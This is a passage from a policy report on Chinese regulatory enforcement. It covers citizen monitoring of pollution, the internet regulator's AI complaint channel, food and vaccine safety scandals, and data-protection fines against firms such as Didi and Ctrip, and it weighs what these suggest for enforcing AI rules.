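Outside monitoring also helped in two related experiments. The 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* describes a 2021 study in which environmental groups monitored badly polluted urban waterways and shared the results with local governments, and pollution fell. *Informal regulation by nongovernmental organizations enhances corporate compliance* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a nationwide randomised trial in which heavily polluting listed companies disclosed more environmental information when an environmental group monitored them. All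 four experiments concern the environment, where Beijing had invited the public to help for years.

### The complaint channel for AI

The CAC, the internet regulator, has issued a similar invitation for AI. In June 2026 its reporting centre opened a dedicated complaint channel to support that year's campaign against AI abuses. The official notice, which appears in Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026), lists 14 kinds of problem that people can report by phone, online or through an app. Seven concern AI services:

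- failure to complete the required filing or registration of a model
- weak safety and content filtering
- unsafe training data
- data poisoning, which means planting false or harmful material for models to learn from
- missing labels on AI-generated content
- use of AI for illegal activities
- poor safety management of open-source models

The other seven categories mostly concern content, such as disinformation, impersonation and material that harms minors. No category covers a developer that skips tests for severe risks or breaks a voluntary safety commitment. A complaint about a dangerous model with public weights might fit the category for open-source models, but the notice doesn't define how such models should be managed safely.

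A report to this channel is a private complaint, the kind that had the smaller effect on factories. It could still have more effect than the complaints about factories did, because it may tell the regulator something new. The environmental bureaus already had the readings that volunteers sent them, but an internet office may not know that a particular app offers virtual girlfriends to fourteen-year-olds.

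The public can't yet tell how well the channel works. The CAC's account of the campaign's first phase, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), mentions the channel and a separate one opened by Jiangsu province, but not the number of complaints or their outcomes. The CAC's general hotline publishes monthly totals but doesn't break them down by subject or platform, according to *China — CIIRC online-report statistics*. The same figures show that the big online platforms handle the overwhelming majority of reports themselves. An earlier channel for AI abuse in the city of Beijing had handled only 26 reports by June 2025, China Daily reported.

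### Which conditions hold for AI

The factory experiment depended on public emissions data. There is no hourly feed of AI violations, but people can test the products they have access to. A volunteer can generate a video and check it for the visible and hidden labels, or ask a chatbot the same risky question every week. With a few hundred apps, researchers could repeat the factory experiment by randomly choosing which violations to post about, which to report privately and which to leave alone. This would also provide a comparison group, which is otherwise missing because the AI rules apply nationwide.

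None of this works for an unreleased model, so only an employee or someone else with inside knowledge could complain about one.

The government also has to tolerate public complaints. The environment ministry had told every city bureau to open social media accounts so people could contact it, and one group in Jiangsu province posted 1,579 complaints about monitored plants in 2018. Even so, Anderson and colleagues found that one city had sued a local group to stop its ratings, and that the government had cancelled another group's plan to send thousands of volunteers to test rural drinking water. Groups could publish scores, but organising large numbers of people was more sensitive.

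Public posts about AI enforcement may face tighter limits, because the CAC also regulates the platforms that would carry them. HRIC (2026), a digest by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, includes a WeChat blogger's account of automated filters that rejected seemingly harmless comments. Censors would probably allow posts about unlabelled deepfakes, since these help the CAC's campaign, but they might block a coordinated series of posts accusing a city's internet office of protecting a local AI company.

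The third condition, that the central government wants the rule obeyed, holds for several of the binding AI rules. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists model registration, safety review and the protection of minors among the campaign's stated targets. Labelling also resembles pollution control in that a platform that already has the software can comply by switching it on.

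Outsiders have much less to cite against a developer when the concern is severe risks. The volunteers in the factory experiment could cite a legal limit and a reading above it, but a developer that tests its model poorly for dangerous capabilities may not have broken any binding rule. An organisation could still rate developers on what they publish about their tests, as the institute rated cities. But the cities were legally required to disclose information, and their leaders had superiors who could punish them. Neither is true of a private developer's voluntary promises. A developer could also improve its rating by publishing more about its tests without making them more thorough.

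## Case studies of food and medicine safety failures

The factory experiments began after an instrument had detected a violation. Other violations stay hidden for months even though several people know about them, and case studies can trace these failures decision by decision. But researchers choose these cases because something went wrong, and much of the detail comes from official inquiries, in which a government describes the failings of its own staff.

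### Melamine in baby milk, 2008

China's dairy output roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007. Many companies bought raw milk from independent collection centres that neither they nor the state supervised. Zhao and Lim's *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* (2008) describes how domestic brands competed on price at the cheap end of the market while the government capped milk prices. Some suppliers watered down their milk to save money.

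Buyers tested the milk for protein, but the usual tests measure nitrogen, whatever its source, as Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Melamine Incident*. Melamine, a chemical used to make plastics, is two thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram registers as more than four grams of protein. If watering down milk cuts its protein from 30 to 24 grams per litre, adding about 1.4 grams of melamine per litre restores the original test result. According to Zhao and Lim, police arrested two brothers who had started adding melamine after failing to sell milk that was too low in protein.

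The main culprit, the Sanlu Group, was based in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province. Government inspectors had not checked its infant formula since December 2005, because the national quality agency exempted companies it considered to have good internal controls. Sanlu was one of 47 exempt dairy companies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind bad baby milk, an ethical gap in China's business*. Ending the exemption earlier might not have helped much, though, because the milk would have passed the standard protein test.

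| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Parents complain to Sanlu about sick babies |
| 1 May 2008 | The first child dies |
| June | Sanlu finds melamine in its products |
| 2 August | Sanlu tells its board and the city government |
| 5 September | Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owns 43% of Sanlu, tells its own government, which alerts Beijing |
| 8 September | A newspaper in Gansu province reports a cluster of babies with kidney stones |
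| 9–10 September | The city tells the province, and the province tells Beijing |
| 11 September | Officials name Sanlu |

Sanlu asked the city of Shijiazhuang to help cover up the problem, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *China milk scandal firm asked for cover up help*, and the city withheld the company's report for over a month while Beijing hosted the Olympics. Fonterra, a foreign shareholder in Sanlu, had urged a recall, but Zhao and Lim write that the local government blocked it. They attribute the city's silence to its dependence on large firms for jobs and revenue. But the company kept quiet for eight months and the city for five weeks, so most of the delay happened before any official knew. The problem was finally exposed by Fonterra and a newspaper in another province, neither of which was under the city's authority.

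By December 2008 the health ministry had counted 294,000 sick children and six deaths. National tests found melamine in formula from 22 of 109 producers. Dairy Foods' *Chinese milk scandal broadens* (2008) reports that Beijing removed the mayor and the head of the quality agency, and that the State Council scrapped the inspection exemption. In January 2009 a court sentenced two men to death, according to DW's *China Sentences Two to Death over Melamine Scandal* (2009). China passed a new Food Safety Law later that year.

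### Falsified vaccine records, 2018

Changchun Changsheng, a major vaccine producer in Jilin province, used expired materials in its rabies vaccine, altered production dates and destroyed evidence during inspections, according to the National Health Commission's *Vaccine maker Changsheng fined 9.1 billion yuan in safety scandal* (2018). Fortune's *China vaccine scandal* (2018) reports that the company had also sold more than 250,000 ineffective vaccines against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

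Weak vaccines are harder to notice than poisoned milk because a child who receives one stays well until exposed to the disease. If the child then falls ill, doctors may not suspect the vaccine. In this case the evidence was in the company's records, where authorities found inconsistencies in late 2017 but did not act at once, according to *Chinese vaccine maker fined $1.3 billion after scandal* (2018). The national drug regulator announced the fraud on 15 July 2018. Press reports at the time credited a tip-off from an employee, which is plausible because an insider would know which records were false.

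The penalties came to about 9.1 billion yuan (1.3 billion US dollars):

| Authority | Penalty | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| National drug regulator | Fine | 12 million |
| Jilin drug regulator | Confiscated products and sales income | 1.89 billion |
| Jilin drug regulator | Fine of three times the products' value | 7.21 billion |

The $1.3 billion fine against a Chinese vaccine maker was the most stringent administrative penalty on record, an official told Caixin Global (*Chinese Vaccine-Maker Fined $1.3 Billion After Scandal*, 2018). The company lost its production licence, and regulators banned 14 executives from the industry. Police had already arrested the chairwoman and 14 other people. The government also fired several national and provincial officials, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

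Jilin's regulator thus put one of the province's own large companies out of business after Premier Li Keqiang had publicly condemned the company and ordered a nationwide inspection of vaccine makers. By then, protecting the company would therefore have been riskier than punishing it. The regulator could also impose a fine that grew with the value of the goods. The fine was about 72,000 times the 100,000 yuan cap that usually applies to fines under a ministry's own AI rules.

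The public record is unclear about how much of the rabies vaccine people received. DW's *China punishes vaccine maker* (2018) reports that officials said the vaccine had not entered the market. Yet Jilin confiscated income from selling defective vaccine. The officials may have been referring only to the batches that inspectors found in July.

In June 2019, China's legislature passed a Vaccine Administration Law. A revision of the drug law that year replaced one-off certificates of good practice with continuing inspections, according to *From Command-Control to Lifecycle Regulation*. Tang and Zhang (2023), in *Reforms in China's Vaccine Administration*, blame recurring vaccine scandals on outdated law and missing information technology. Beijing can fix both of these more easily than it can fix a regulator's reluctance to act on its findings.

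### Lead in kindergarten food, 2025

In early 2024 the principal of a private kindergarten in Tianshui, Gansu province, wanted brighter-looking food to attract parents. With the investor's consent, a cook bought pigments online that were labelled inedible. The yellow one was 21% lead. From May 2024 the kitchen used the pigments about six times a month in cakes and sausage rolls, which contained over 2,000 times the legal limit of lead. The provincial inquiry's report, which Chongqing Daily (2025) printed in full, gives these details and an unusually complete account of the officials who could have stopped the pigments' use.

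The district education bureau knew the kindergarten was enrolling children without a licence and ignored it. The district market regulator, responsible for food safety, inspected every quarter, but the inquiry called the checks a formality. A local inspector had accepted meals and shopping cards from the investor. A camera installed in the kitchen under a transparency scheme recorded staff preparing the food, and police later used the footage as evidence.

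A city hospital had the clearest warning, because it found high blood lead in seven children from the kindergarten between May 2024 and June 2025. One of them tested high six times from November 2024 onwards. Nobody connected the cases or alerted the kindergarten. Laboratory staff changed two of the results, lowering one from 440 to 103 micrograms per litre and the other from 292 to 42.

Some parents took their children to hospitals in Xi'an, in the neighbouring province. One mother said that a Tianshui department had called her child's blood lead level normal and that a Xi'an hospital then measured 528 micrograms, according to a report carried by KEYT. The district's market regulator and police received a report about the children on 1 July 2025 (Ma and Zhou, 2025, *8 held after children found with abnormal blood lead levels*).

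The provincial disease control centre then tested 267 blood samples and got badly wrong results. Its staff let the samples stand for two hours and 40 minutes, so the blood cells sank, and tested only the plasma on top, although most of the lead in blood is in the red cells. The inquiry treated this as a serious breach of procedure and did not call it deliberate, but it found that the centre later obstructed the investigation.

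On 12 July the province took over the inquiry, and the State Council's food safety office sent a team to supervise it. By the final count, 247 of the 251 children and 28 of the 34 staff had abnormal lead levels. Investigators opened cases against 17 people from the district, the hospital and the disease control centre, and began accountability proceedings against ten senior officials, including Tianshui's Party secretary and mayor. In October 2026 a court sentenced the operator to life in prison, the principal to 15 years and four kitchen staff to between six and eight years, according to China Daily's *Gansu kindergarten operator sentenced to life in lead poisoning case* (2026).

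The province ran the inquiry, so Tianshui was investigated by a higher level of government, but the province was also investigating its own disease control centre and health commission. China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese writing, translated a blogger's complaint that the report blamed testers and laboratories without establishing who gave the orders. Censors removed at least ten of the roughly two dozen articles on the case that the site had saved.

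Local governments had concealed lead poisoning before, too. Human Rights Watch's *My Children Have Been Poisoned*, based on interviews in four other provinces in 2009 and 2010, found that they had restricted blood tests and withheld results. Those children lived near polluting factories, so officials had an economic reason to hide the problem. One private kindergarten matters little to a city's economy, so bribes and fear of blame are likelier motives in Tianshui.

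### Are there simply too many producers to regulate?

The political scientist John Yasuda argues in *On Feeding the Masses* (2017) that the main obstacle to food safety in China is scale. The book draws on more than 200 interviews, according to a review by IIAS (2018), an Asian studies institute. Yasuda's earlier article, *Why Food Safety Fails in China* (2015), contrasts this with the usual explanations of corruption, local obstruction and weak state capacity.

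In this account, scale causes several problems. Regulators disagree about which level of government should be in charge and struggle to reconcile the demands of different levels. A uniform rule also has to fit very different producers, such as a dairy that can test every delivery in its own laboratory and a farmer with five cows who can't. But if each county adapts the rule to its own farmers, milk from the laxest county can end up in shops everywhere.

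Yasuda contrasts food with aviation in the Asterisk interview *China's Policy Failures*. China's aviation regulator ran pilot projects involving airlines, Boeing and Airbus, and the safety record improved dramatically. Aviation has far fewer companies to supervise than farming, but that may not be the only reason it did better. A plane crash is also almost impossible to hide, and foreign manufacturers have their own reasons to investigate one.

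The melamine case only partly supports the argument. Scattered, unsupervised collection centres made the adulteration possible, and companies with their own farms had more control over their milk. But Sanlu, Mengniu and Yili were among the country's biggest dairies and could test for melamine once babies fell ill. Sanlu tested and then kept the result from the authorities for weeks.

Changsheng, a large, licensed manufacturer that falsified its own records, is a stronger counterexample. Authorities noticed inconsistencies months before they acted. The number of kindergartens doesn't explain Tianshui well either. China had 274,000 in 2023, but inspectors visited this one four times a year. Having few producers makes violations easier to find, but it doesn't make officials act on them. The small number of frontier AI developers is therefore encouraging only for detection. A large company may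 even get more protection because its city has more to lose.

### Did the reforms make food and medicine safer?

The laws became stricter, but the evidence on results is thin. *Has China's dairy market recovered from the 2008 melamine scandal?* (Wang, Murphy and Zou, 2026) found that milk production grew by 2.3 million tonnes a year from 1995 to 2008 and then stagnated for a decade. Consumption kept rising, and imports filled the gap, reaching the equivalent of 22.7 million tonnes of milk in 2021. The study attributes the stagnation mainly to lost trust, though its model can't rule out other causes from the same years. If so, consumers' distrust hurt the dairy industry for longer than state penalties did, but it hurt honest producers too. The figures also measure what consumers believed about Chinese milk, and those beliefs may have lagged well behind any change in its safety.

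Complaints are no better a guide, because a rise could mean that food had got worse or that people had become more worried and more willing to complain. Consumer complaints about food rose by 22% from 2010 to 2011, according to the Paulson Institute's *How China Can Fix Its Food Safety System*, a summary of a memo in which Yasuda called the system failing and getting worse.

The share of food samples that pass inspection, the most obvious measure, can be very misleading, as the Tianshui case shows. Investigators took 93 samples at the kindergarten, including meals, ingredients, water, toys and utensils. Two meals and two samples of flour residue had high lead levels, and the other 89 samples were within the limits or had no detectable lead. The pass rate was therefore about 96% in a kindergarten where 98% of the children had abnormal blood lead. A pass rate also covers only the substances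 that inspectors test for. In 2008 they didn't test for melamine, and adding it made bad milk more likely to pass.

Heavier penalties have a mixed record. China executed two people over melamine in November 2009. In January 2010, Common Dreams (2010) reported a new case of toxic milk that officials had allegedly kept from the public for almost a year. The offence may have predated the executions, but the alleged concealment continued after a mayor had lost his job over the 2008 scandal. The threat of prison also can't deter people who don't understand the danger. The principal in the Tianshui case ate the coloured food herself and had a blood lead level of 169 micrograms per litre.

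In 2018 Beijing merged several agencies, including the food and drug regulator, into a single market regulator. The purpose was to stop them passing responsibility to one another, according to *Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy in China*. In Tianshui one of the merged offices was clearly responsible for the kindergarten's food but still failed to check it properly. Clear responsibility was evidently not enough to ensure proper checks there, though a single failure can't show that the merger did no good elsewhere. In 2026 Wang and colleagues still list weak local enforcement and persistent safety breaches among the dairy industry's problems.

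There is good evidence that scandals changed the law and ended particular practices, such as the inspection exemption. It is still uncertain whether food and medicine became safer on average.

### Enforcement after a scandal

In all three cases, someone in a position to act had a warning at least half a year before the public did.

| Case | Who had the warning | When | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
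| Melamine | Sanlu | December 2007 | September 2008 |
| Changsheng | Authorities | Late 2017 | July 2018 |
| Tianshui | City hospital | By November 2024 | July 2025 |

Once the public knew, the government responded quickly and harshly. Beijing or the province took over, police made arrests, senior officials lost their posts or faced investigation, and inspectors checked similar businesses elsewhere. Within days of the Tianshui report, local governments across China were inspecting kindergarten kitchens, according to *Lead exposure prompts school food safety inspections* (Zou, 2025). New laws followed within about a year of the melamine and Changsheng scandals. These responses resemble the pollution campaigns, except that they start when a scandal breaks.

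Officials who expect to be punished for a safety problem have reason to hide it as well as to prevent it, as they do under a limit on recorded incidents. Reporting the problem is sure to get them into trouble now, while hiding it gets them into trouble only if someone else reveals it. Severe punishment strengthens both motives, and the motive to hide weakens only if outsiders are likely to discover the problem.

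Learning from scandals works best when the harm is visible and society can survive the first instance. In a hypothetical example, one hazard injures 1,000 people every year and another injures 50,000 people once in 50 years, so both average 1,000 injuries a year. If the first incident leads to a law that ends the hazard, the law comes after 1,000 injuries from the frequent hazard and 50,000 from the rare one. Over 50 years, such laws prevent 98% of the injuries from the frequent hazard and none of those from the rare one.

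People also have to be able to trace the harm to its source. Kidney stones are rare in babies, so 14 cases were enough for a newspaper to notice, and the babies had drunk the same brand of formula. Harm from an AI companion app could also be traceable, since a family can often name the app and show its messages to their child. But if someone used a model to plan a biological attack, the first clear evidence might be the attack itself, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used.

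The Changsheng case shows that false records can be enough to bring down a company, even without a count of victims. But the public already understood what a bad vaccine could do and remembered the deaths from tainted milk. A developer that falsified a test for dangerous capabilities would probably cause less outrage, because few people know what such a test is for.

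## Data protection enforcement by the internet regulator

Data protection is the closest precedent for AI, because the CAC leads enforcement in both areas. Other agencies regulate pollution, food and medicine, so their record is only indirect evidence about the CAC. The CAC also deals with many of the same companies in both areas. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance ran some of China's most popular apps long before they offered chatbots. MIIT and the police also work in both areas. Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes a few weeks in mid-2025 when these agencies ran simultaneous campaigns on generative AI, mobile apps and facial recognition.

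The data rules should be easier to enforce than the AI rules because they rest on a statute that allows much larger fines. If the CAC punishes data violations lightly, it will probably punish most AI violations lightly too, except those involving political content, which is a higher priority for the agency.

### The law and the usual sequence

The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. It usually requires apps to get users' informed consent before collecting their data, lets them collect only what they need, and sets extra conditions for sending the data abroad. The CAC coordinates enforcement, while other ministries supervise their own industries and local governments have offices down to the county level.

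Enforcement often starts when officials summon the head of a company to discuss a serious risk or a leak. If they confirm a violation, they issue a rectification order, confiscate any illegal income and may suspend the app. Under Article 66, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, they can add a fine of up to 1 million yuan only if the company refuses to correct the violation. In grave cases, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, and the authorities can close the business. Managers personally face fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 1 million in grave cases.

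In an ordinary case, a company that waits until officials catch it and then complies at once pays no fine. Only authorities at the provincial level or higher can impose the penalties for grave cases, which include large fines. The internet office of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, would have to pass such a case up to Zhejiang province. Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, so their internet offices can impose these penalties themselves.

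Prosecutors also enforce data protection rules. They prosecuted more than 5,400 people for crimes involving personal information in the first 11 months of 2025 and filed 4,086 public interest cases, according to China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026).

### How the app campaigns work

In October 2019, MIIT, the CAC and two other agencies launched a campaign against privacy violations in apps, which MIIT renewed in 2020, 2021 and 2023. For *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 engineers who had worked on getting apps through the campaign's reviews.

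Every month or two, officials pick a batch of apps, mostly popular ones, and have a state institute or private company test them. They publish the names of those that fail and send the test reports to the app stores, which pass them on to the developers. A developer typically has five working days to submit a corrected version. If that version also fails, officials tell the stores to remove the app. The stores also have to test every new app themselves, which saves the government much of the inspection work. The testers rely on a 2019 guideline that isn't legally binding but has become the standard in practice, much as recommended standards have for chatbot approvals.

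By June 2022 MIIT had reviewed over 3.22 million apps, and app stores had removed at least 3,000, or about one in a thousand. Many more may have broken the rules, because apps were not removed if their developers fixed the problems in time.

Six of the engineers thought the campaigns had reduced the number of invasive apps. One had worked on a flashlight app that read users' calendars and signed them up for charges they hadn't authorised. But the engineers said that app stores rely mainly on automated tests for obscure apps and reserve manual checks for well-known ones, and that different stores judge the same app differently.

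Six engineers worried about evasion. One claimed that most companies use a remote server to switch off invasive functions during a review and switch them back on after approval, as power plants did with their scrubbers. A single engineer can't know what most companies do, but Jing and colleagues recruited mainly from online groups devoted to privacy compliance, so their interviewees' employers probably take the rules more seriously than most.

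### What changed inside the apps

*Before and after China's new Data Laws* (Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of each of 634 Chinese iPhone apps, one from early 2020 and one from October 2021. It checked them for consent requests and for tracking libraries, ready-made code that can send data about users to other companies.

| | Early 2020 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that asked for consent | 22% | 45% |
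| Tracking domains contacted before the user did anything (average) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Tracking libraries per app (average) | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The number of apps that asked for consent doubled, but tracking hardly changed. In both years, about three quarters of the apps contacted at least one tracking domain as soon as they opened, before the user could consent. Of the 274 apps that asked for consent in 2021, 77% let users only accept or refuse, and those apps usually closed if the user refused. Under a national standard, refusing consent for one function must not block the others.

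The difference may be because an inspector can see a missing consent request on the first screen but needs special software to find trackers. This fits the engineers' accounts that the stores' tools easily detect an app that reads a phone's identification numbers but can't recognise most information about the user, such as family details. Jing and colleagues cite other research that found fewer apps collecting those identification numbers since the campaigns began. Like officials along the rivers, app developers seem to have improved most where somebody was measuring.

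The comparison can't show what the law achieved. The first set of downloads came after the app campaigns had begun, and the second came after the legislature had passed the law but a few weeks before it took effect. Apple also restricted tracking on its phones in April 2021. The consent figure is uncertain too. Kollnig and colleagues counted any kind of agreement as consent, which makes the apps look better, but they could have missed requests that appeared only after a user logged in, which would make the apps look worse.

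### Didi's fine

Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York in June 2021. CAC officials had reportedly cautioned it to delay until it had reviewed its network security (Fortune, 2021). Two days after the listing, the CAC began investigating and Chinese app stores removed the app. The share price fell 20% (The China Project, *How Didi's shocking-but-inevitable delisting happened, in six steps*). Less than a year after the listing, shareholders voted to leave the New York exchange. Didi said leaving was key to completing the review and resuming normal operations (BBC, *What Didi's US exit tells us about China and Wall Street*).

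In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, translated the decision and an official's answers to journalists. The CAC listed 16 violations, including the excessive collection of 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data, and said the earliest dated from June 2015.

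The violations may well have been real, but the CAC itself said they had gone on for six years before it opened a review. It acted two days after Didi reportedly ignored its advice. The official called the penalty "special", accused Didi of feigning compliance and kept the national security findings secret. Brussee concludes in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing’s rectification of tech sector* that the real motive appears to have been national security. Weak legal powers could explain some of the delay, since the Personal Information Protection Law took effect only four months after the review began. But the app campaigns had been running since 2019, so officials could have acted earlier against at least some of the data collection by Didi's apps.

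### Ctrip's fine

In a more ordinary case, Shanghai's internet office fined Ctrip, Trip.com Group's travel platform, 10 million yuan on 13 June 2026 for illegally sending personal data abroad. China Briefing's *Ctrip PIPL fine lessons for foreign companies* calls this the highest fine so far for that kind of violation.

The public statement didn't specify what Ctrip had done. Companies that export the data of more than a million people in a year generally need to pass a CAC security assessment first. China Briefing presumes that Ctrip skipped the assessment, submitted it incorrectly or used a procedure meant for smaller exporters, but Luo (2026) writes in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* that Ctrip had obtained approval and failed to comply with it fully.

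This would matter because the authorities seem to punish companies more heavily for disobeying a direct instruction than for breaking a general rule, as they did with Didi. In another Shanghai case, a hotel management company applied to export several kinds of data, exported some that the CAC had expressly refused, and was fined. A Shanghai property management company that had never applied received only a warning and a rectification order. CMS's *MNC in China Receives Administrative Penalty for Non-Compliant Cross-Border Personal Information Transfer* reports that Dior received the same penalty in 2025, after a data breach led investigators to its illegal transfers.

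Six weeks after the data fine, the market regulator penalised Trip.com Group for abusing its dominant position. It confiscated 1.658 billion yuan and fined the company a further 3.521 billion, according to The Star's *Chinese regulator fines C-trip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026). The company's stock exchange announcement, relayed by Zhitongcaijing (2026), put the fine at 7.5% of its 2025 domestic sales, which implies sales of about 47 billion yuan. Didi's revenue was 178 billion yuan in 2021, according to Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022).

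| Fine | Yuan | Share of annual sales |
|---|---|---|
| Didi, data and security, 2022 | 8.026 billion | 4.5% |
| Ctrip, data, June 2026 | 10 million | 0.02% |
| Trip.com Group, monopoly, July 2026 | 3.521 billion | 7.5% |

The data fine was worth less than two hours of the group's domestic sales.

### Summonses, warnings and fines

The CAC issues far fewer fines than summonses, according to its yearly totals for 2022, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 figures come from China Daily's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026), the 2024 figures from China Daily's *China intensifies law enforcement in cyberspace* (2025), and the 2022 figures from Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023).

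| Year | Platforms summoned | Warnings | Platforms fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,608 (investigated) | 6,767 | 512 |
| 2024 | 11,159 | 4,046 including fines | Included in warnings |
| 2025 | 5,811 | 1,646 | 521 |

China's internet regulator issued 521 fines nationwide in 2025, one for every 11 summonses. The ratio was lower in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, where officials held 259 talks and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. The national totals cover illegal content as well as data violations, so we can't tell how many of the fines concerned personal data.

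Individual cases show more clearly what officials punish. On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten cases, which Xinhua carried in full. Two concerned AI services and eight concerned cybersecurity and data. Local offices fined the organisations in six of those eight cases and only warned those in the other two. One of the organisations warned ran a fitness app that would not track a run unless users granted access to their location, phone and storage.

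In one case, an internet office in Henan province ordered a hospital to fix a weak password that exposed patient records, then sent inspectors back to check whether the violation had ended. They found that the hospital's firewall and other security tools had stopped working because their licences had expired. The system still had 700 vulnerabilities, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable. The office then fined both the hospital and the manager responsible.

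Officials took years to act in some of the other cases. A Shanghai company had been sending users' names, phone numbers and passwords abroad since 2022. Another had left a weak administrator password in place from 2020 until hackers broke into its website in April 2026. A property company in Chongqing had collected over 5,000 items of customers' facial data for marketing without their separate consent. HexCode wrote in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) that it had seen no earlier public case under the law's article on cameras in public places, although the law was almost five years old.

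### Can a small fine deter?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more from breaking it than the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment times the cost of the punishment. For ordinary data violations, both the chance and the cost are small. In April 2026, Zhejiang's internet office fined a technology company 50,000 yuan after hackers exploited a weak password and stole its data, according to Luo.

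Companies risk more than fines. Suppose an app company has annual revenue of 1 billion yuan and earns an extra 2 million by collecting more data than it needs (all the figures in the table are invented). Being removed from the app stores for a month would cost it about half a month's revenue, because existing users can keep using the app. A crackdown like the one on Didi would cost it a year's revenue, including the fine, the lost business and the fall in the company's value.

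| Consequence | Chance in a year | Cost (million yuan) | Expected cost (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Removal from app stores for a month | 1% | 40 | 0.40 |
| Crackdown like Didi's | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| Total | | | 2.45 |

The fine would have to be 40 times larger to outweigh the gain on its own. Even with app removal added, the company profits from the violation. Only the remote chance of a crackdown makes compliance the better choice.

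That chance deters excessive data collection only if the collection itself triggers a crackdown. The Didi case suggests that defying the regulator is more dangerous than collecting too much data. If heeding officials' warnings cuts the company's risk of a crackdown by three quarters, its expected penalty falls to 0.95 million yuan, and it can keep collecting the data at a profit. It can also reduce the first two risks by obeying any rectification order immediately.

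A small fine can still change this calculation, because it shows the company that officials are watching and will see a second violation as defiance. If the chance of removal from the app stores rises from 1% to 10% after a fine, the expected cost of removal alone becomes 4 million yuan, twice what the company gains. Small fines may therefore deter repeat violations more than first violations.

Decision-makers also have personal reasons for caution. Engineers told Jing and colleagues that their employers cut the pay or bonuses of staff blamed for a violation. A manager who faces a personal fine and gets little of the profit from the extra data may be more careful than the company's finances alone would suggest.

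### Leniency, crackdown and relaxation

The chance of a severe penalty also changes with the political climate. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024), her book on how China regulates its big technology companies, that regulators go through a cycle in which they are lenient for years, then crack down hard, then relax. She summarised the argument in an interview with The Wire China.

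Zhang's explanation is that Chinese regulators answer to their superiors and face few other checks. While top leaders wanted consumer internet companies to grow, agencies avoided strict action that might seem to contradict them. When the leaders signalled a crackdown in late 2020, agencies overreached because they wanted to prove their loyalty and expand their powers, and companies put up little resistance. The crackdown frightened investors, which made regulators cautious again. In December 2023, the market reacted so badly to draft video game rules that Zhang thought any agency now had to be extremely careful.

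Zhang placed AI at the start of a new cycle. She thought regulators were highly unlikely to take very aggressive action against large AI companies, though they might prosecute individuals who made deepfakes.

The largest penalties since 2022 fit the cycle fairly well. Ctrip's fine, the record for illegal data transfers, is about one eight-hundredth of Didi's. Very large penalties returned in 2026. CMS's *China regulatory update* reports that the market regulator took 3.6 billion yuan from seven e-commerce platforms over food safety in April, and in July the regulator penalised Trip.com. This could be the start of another crackdown, but both penalties came from the market regulator, so they are weak evidence about the CAC. The theory is also hard to disprove because it has no timetable.

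Routine enforcement fits less well with the idea that the CAC relaxed after 2022. The CAC summoned 30% more platforms in 2024 than it had investigated in 2022, though the number summoned fell by almost half in 2025. It fined nearly the same number of platforms in 2025 as in 2022, and it joined new national campaigns on personal data in 2025 and 2026. Some figures do suggest relaxation. Warnings fell by three quarters between 2022 and 2025, and the CAC took down 200 apps in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *China recent enforcement trends* (2025), compared with 420 in 2022. Changes in how the CAC counts cases could account for part of either trend.

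Ctrip's fine also has a simpler explanation. DLA Piper, a law firm, argues that companies had a long time to learn the rules on data transfers and that this period is over. If so, penalties would rise as a law matures, whatever the political mood. A lack of legal powers may also explain some of the leniency before 2021. The next time Beijing worries about growth, data fines should shrink again if Zhang is right, but hold steady or keep rising if the law is simply maturing.

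### How the regulator chooses its cases

When it fined Didi, the CAC said it would publicise more cases as warnings. Cases chosen as warnings are probably clearer and more serious than average. The CAC's offices fined six of the eight organisations in the September data cases, but that doesn't mean three quarters of all violators are fined.

The September notice also omits the companies' full names and the size of the fines, so outsiders can't compare a fine with the company's revenue or check whether the company broke the law again. Shanghai may look stricter than it is, because internet offices in other provinces don't publish their cases as actively, according to DLA Piper.

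Random inspections would be a better guide. Beijing's regulators checked 197 randomly chosen apps in 2025 and found problems such as missing privacy policies and unauthorised data collection, according to Li. If they repeated the checks each year and published the share of apps that failed, outsiders could see whether compliance was improving.

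## Penalties and campaigns under the AI rules since 2023

In most data cases, the CAC acts after a company has broken a rule. It can also act before a public chatbot launches, because a service that could sway public opinion must first complete a filing.

### How a chatbot gets approved

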